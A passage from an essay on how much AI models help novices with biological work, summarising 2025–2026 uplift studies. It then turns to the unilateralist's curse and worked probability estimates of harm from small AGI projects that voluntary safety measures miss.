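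*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, challenged the early reading of this result as good evidence that practical skill was the main obstacle. For the paper, published in November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-joining task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right pieces of DNA, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical step may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

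The 29 may also have been more skilful than the rest, in which case 41 percent would be too high for an average participant. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the failure, and bad advice is easier to fix than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models might well show a larger benefit.

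AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one set of virology questions, they scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without. The UK AI Security Institute had found a similar effect by the end of 2025, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts who used AI to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet.

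AISI also states that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed, but it published no figures for this. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their cell-growing task and did not find a clear one.

In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) concluded that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier. Robots may lower that barrier. In three experiments they describe, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. The robot came from Opentrons, a company that started as a project at Genspace.

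In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people rely too much on inexperience to prevent the misuse of biology. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which a person can learn. Most community biologists already have those skills. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. If so, trials on novices understate how much AI could help a typical member of a community laboratory.

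The trials suggest that the difficulty of biological work still protects the public, but less than it used to. Difficulty never gave the public much protection from small AGI projects, because their work is almost entirely digital. AI can help with nearly every step, and running a working program takes no manual skill.

### The unilateralist's curse

Norms that reach most people may be enough when the rest can do little damage, but they are much less reassuring when one team can do something irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

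The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think it should stay secret, but one member disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

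Everyone in the example means well. The trouble is that people make mistakes when they estimate whether an action will do more good than harm, and the person who acts is usually the one who has overestimated the benefits most. Suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful, and that each team able to publish it has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it would be beneficial. With five teams, the chance that at least one publishes is about 10 percent. With 72 teams it is

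1 − 0.98⁷² ≈ 77%

More teams mean more chances for a mistake, even if each is as careful as before.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think. A team that is alone in wanting to publish should ask why everyone else has held back. This is sensible advice, but a team that distrusts the large companies can easily answer that the companies are holding back to protect their profits and power.

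The curse can also prevent useful work. If any one person can block a project, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. A review board that gave each member a veto would have this problem, so the curse does not justify giving everyone the power to block projects.

### When most teams are covered

A rough calculation shows how much can depend on the teams that a safety measure misses. The numbers are invented, apart from the 72 projects, which come from the 2020 survey. Suppose that each project has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

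1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%

Suppose a safety measure reaches 58 of the projects, about four in five, and cuts their risk to 0.1 percent. The chance would then fall to 18 percent, a great success for a voluntary measure.

That result assumes that the 14 projects outside are no more dangerous than the others. They may be worse, because a team that refuses safety tests may be careless in other ways too. If each of the 14 has a 5 percent risk, the measure achieves much less:

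| Risk for each of the 58 teams | Risk for each of the 14 teams outside | Chance of serious harm from at least one team |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 54% |
| 0% | 5% | 51% |

If the riskier 14 projects stay outside, the same tenfold improvement among the other 58 lowers the chance of an incident only from 73 to 54 percent. Making those 58 perfectly safe would lower it by just three more points. Persuading the 14 to be as careful as everyone else, which would cut their risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, would lower the chance from 73 to 52 percent even if the other 58 changed nothing, because the 14 are a fifth of the projects but account for more than half of the expected incidents.

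The assumption of independence also matters, because many small teams build on the same few open models, and a flaw in one model could cause incidents at several teams at once. If each team's risk stays the same, shared flaws usually make a year with no incidents more likely, but they also make it more likely that a year with any incidents will have several.

One objection is that most small AGI projects pose almost no risk of this kind. A group can say it is building AGI without being able to, and many of these projects will stall, as projects in community biology do. If 70 of the 72 could do no serious harm and the other two each had a 1 percent annual risk of causing an incident, the chance of an incident would be only about 2 percent a year. A measure that reached the 70 and missed the other two would then do nothing to reduce that risk, even though it covered almost every project.

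This objection is probably right about most projects most of the time. It is less reliable as a forecast, because a small team can now start from an open model only a few months behind the best public ones and change what its system can do by downloading a better model. Nobody has measured the risk at any of these teams, so there is no evidence for either figure, 1 percent or almost zero. Anyone deciding where to focus limited effort would need to know which teams have capable systems and what those systems are allowed to do. The teams most likely to answer are those that already accept outside advice.
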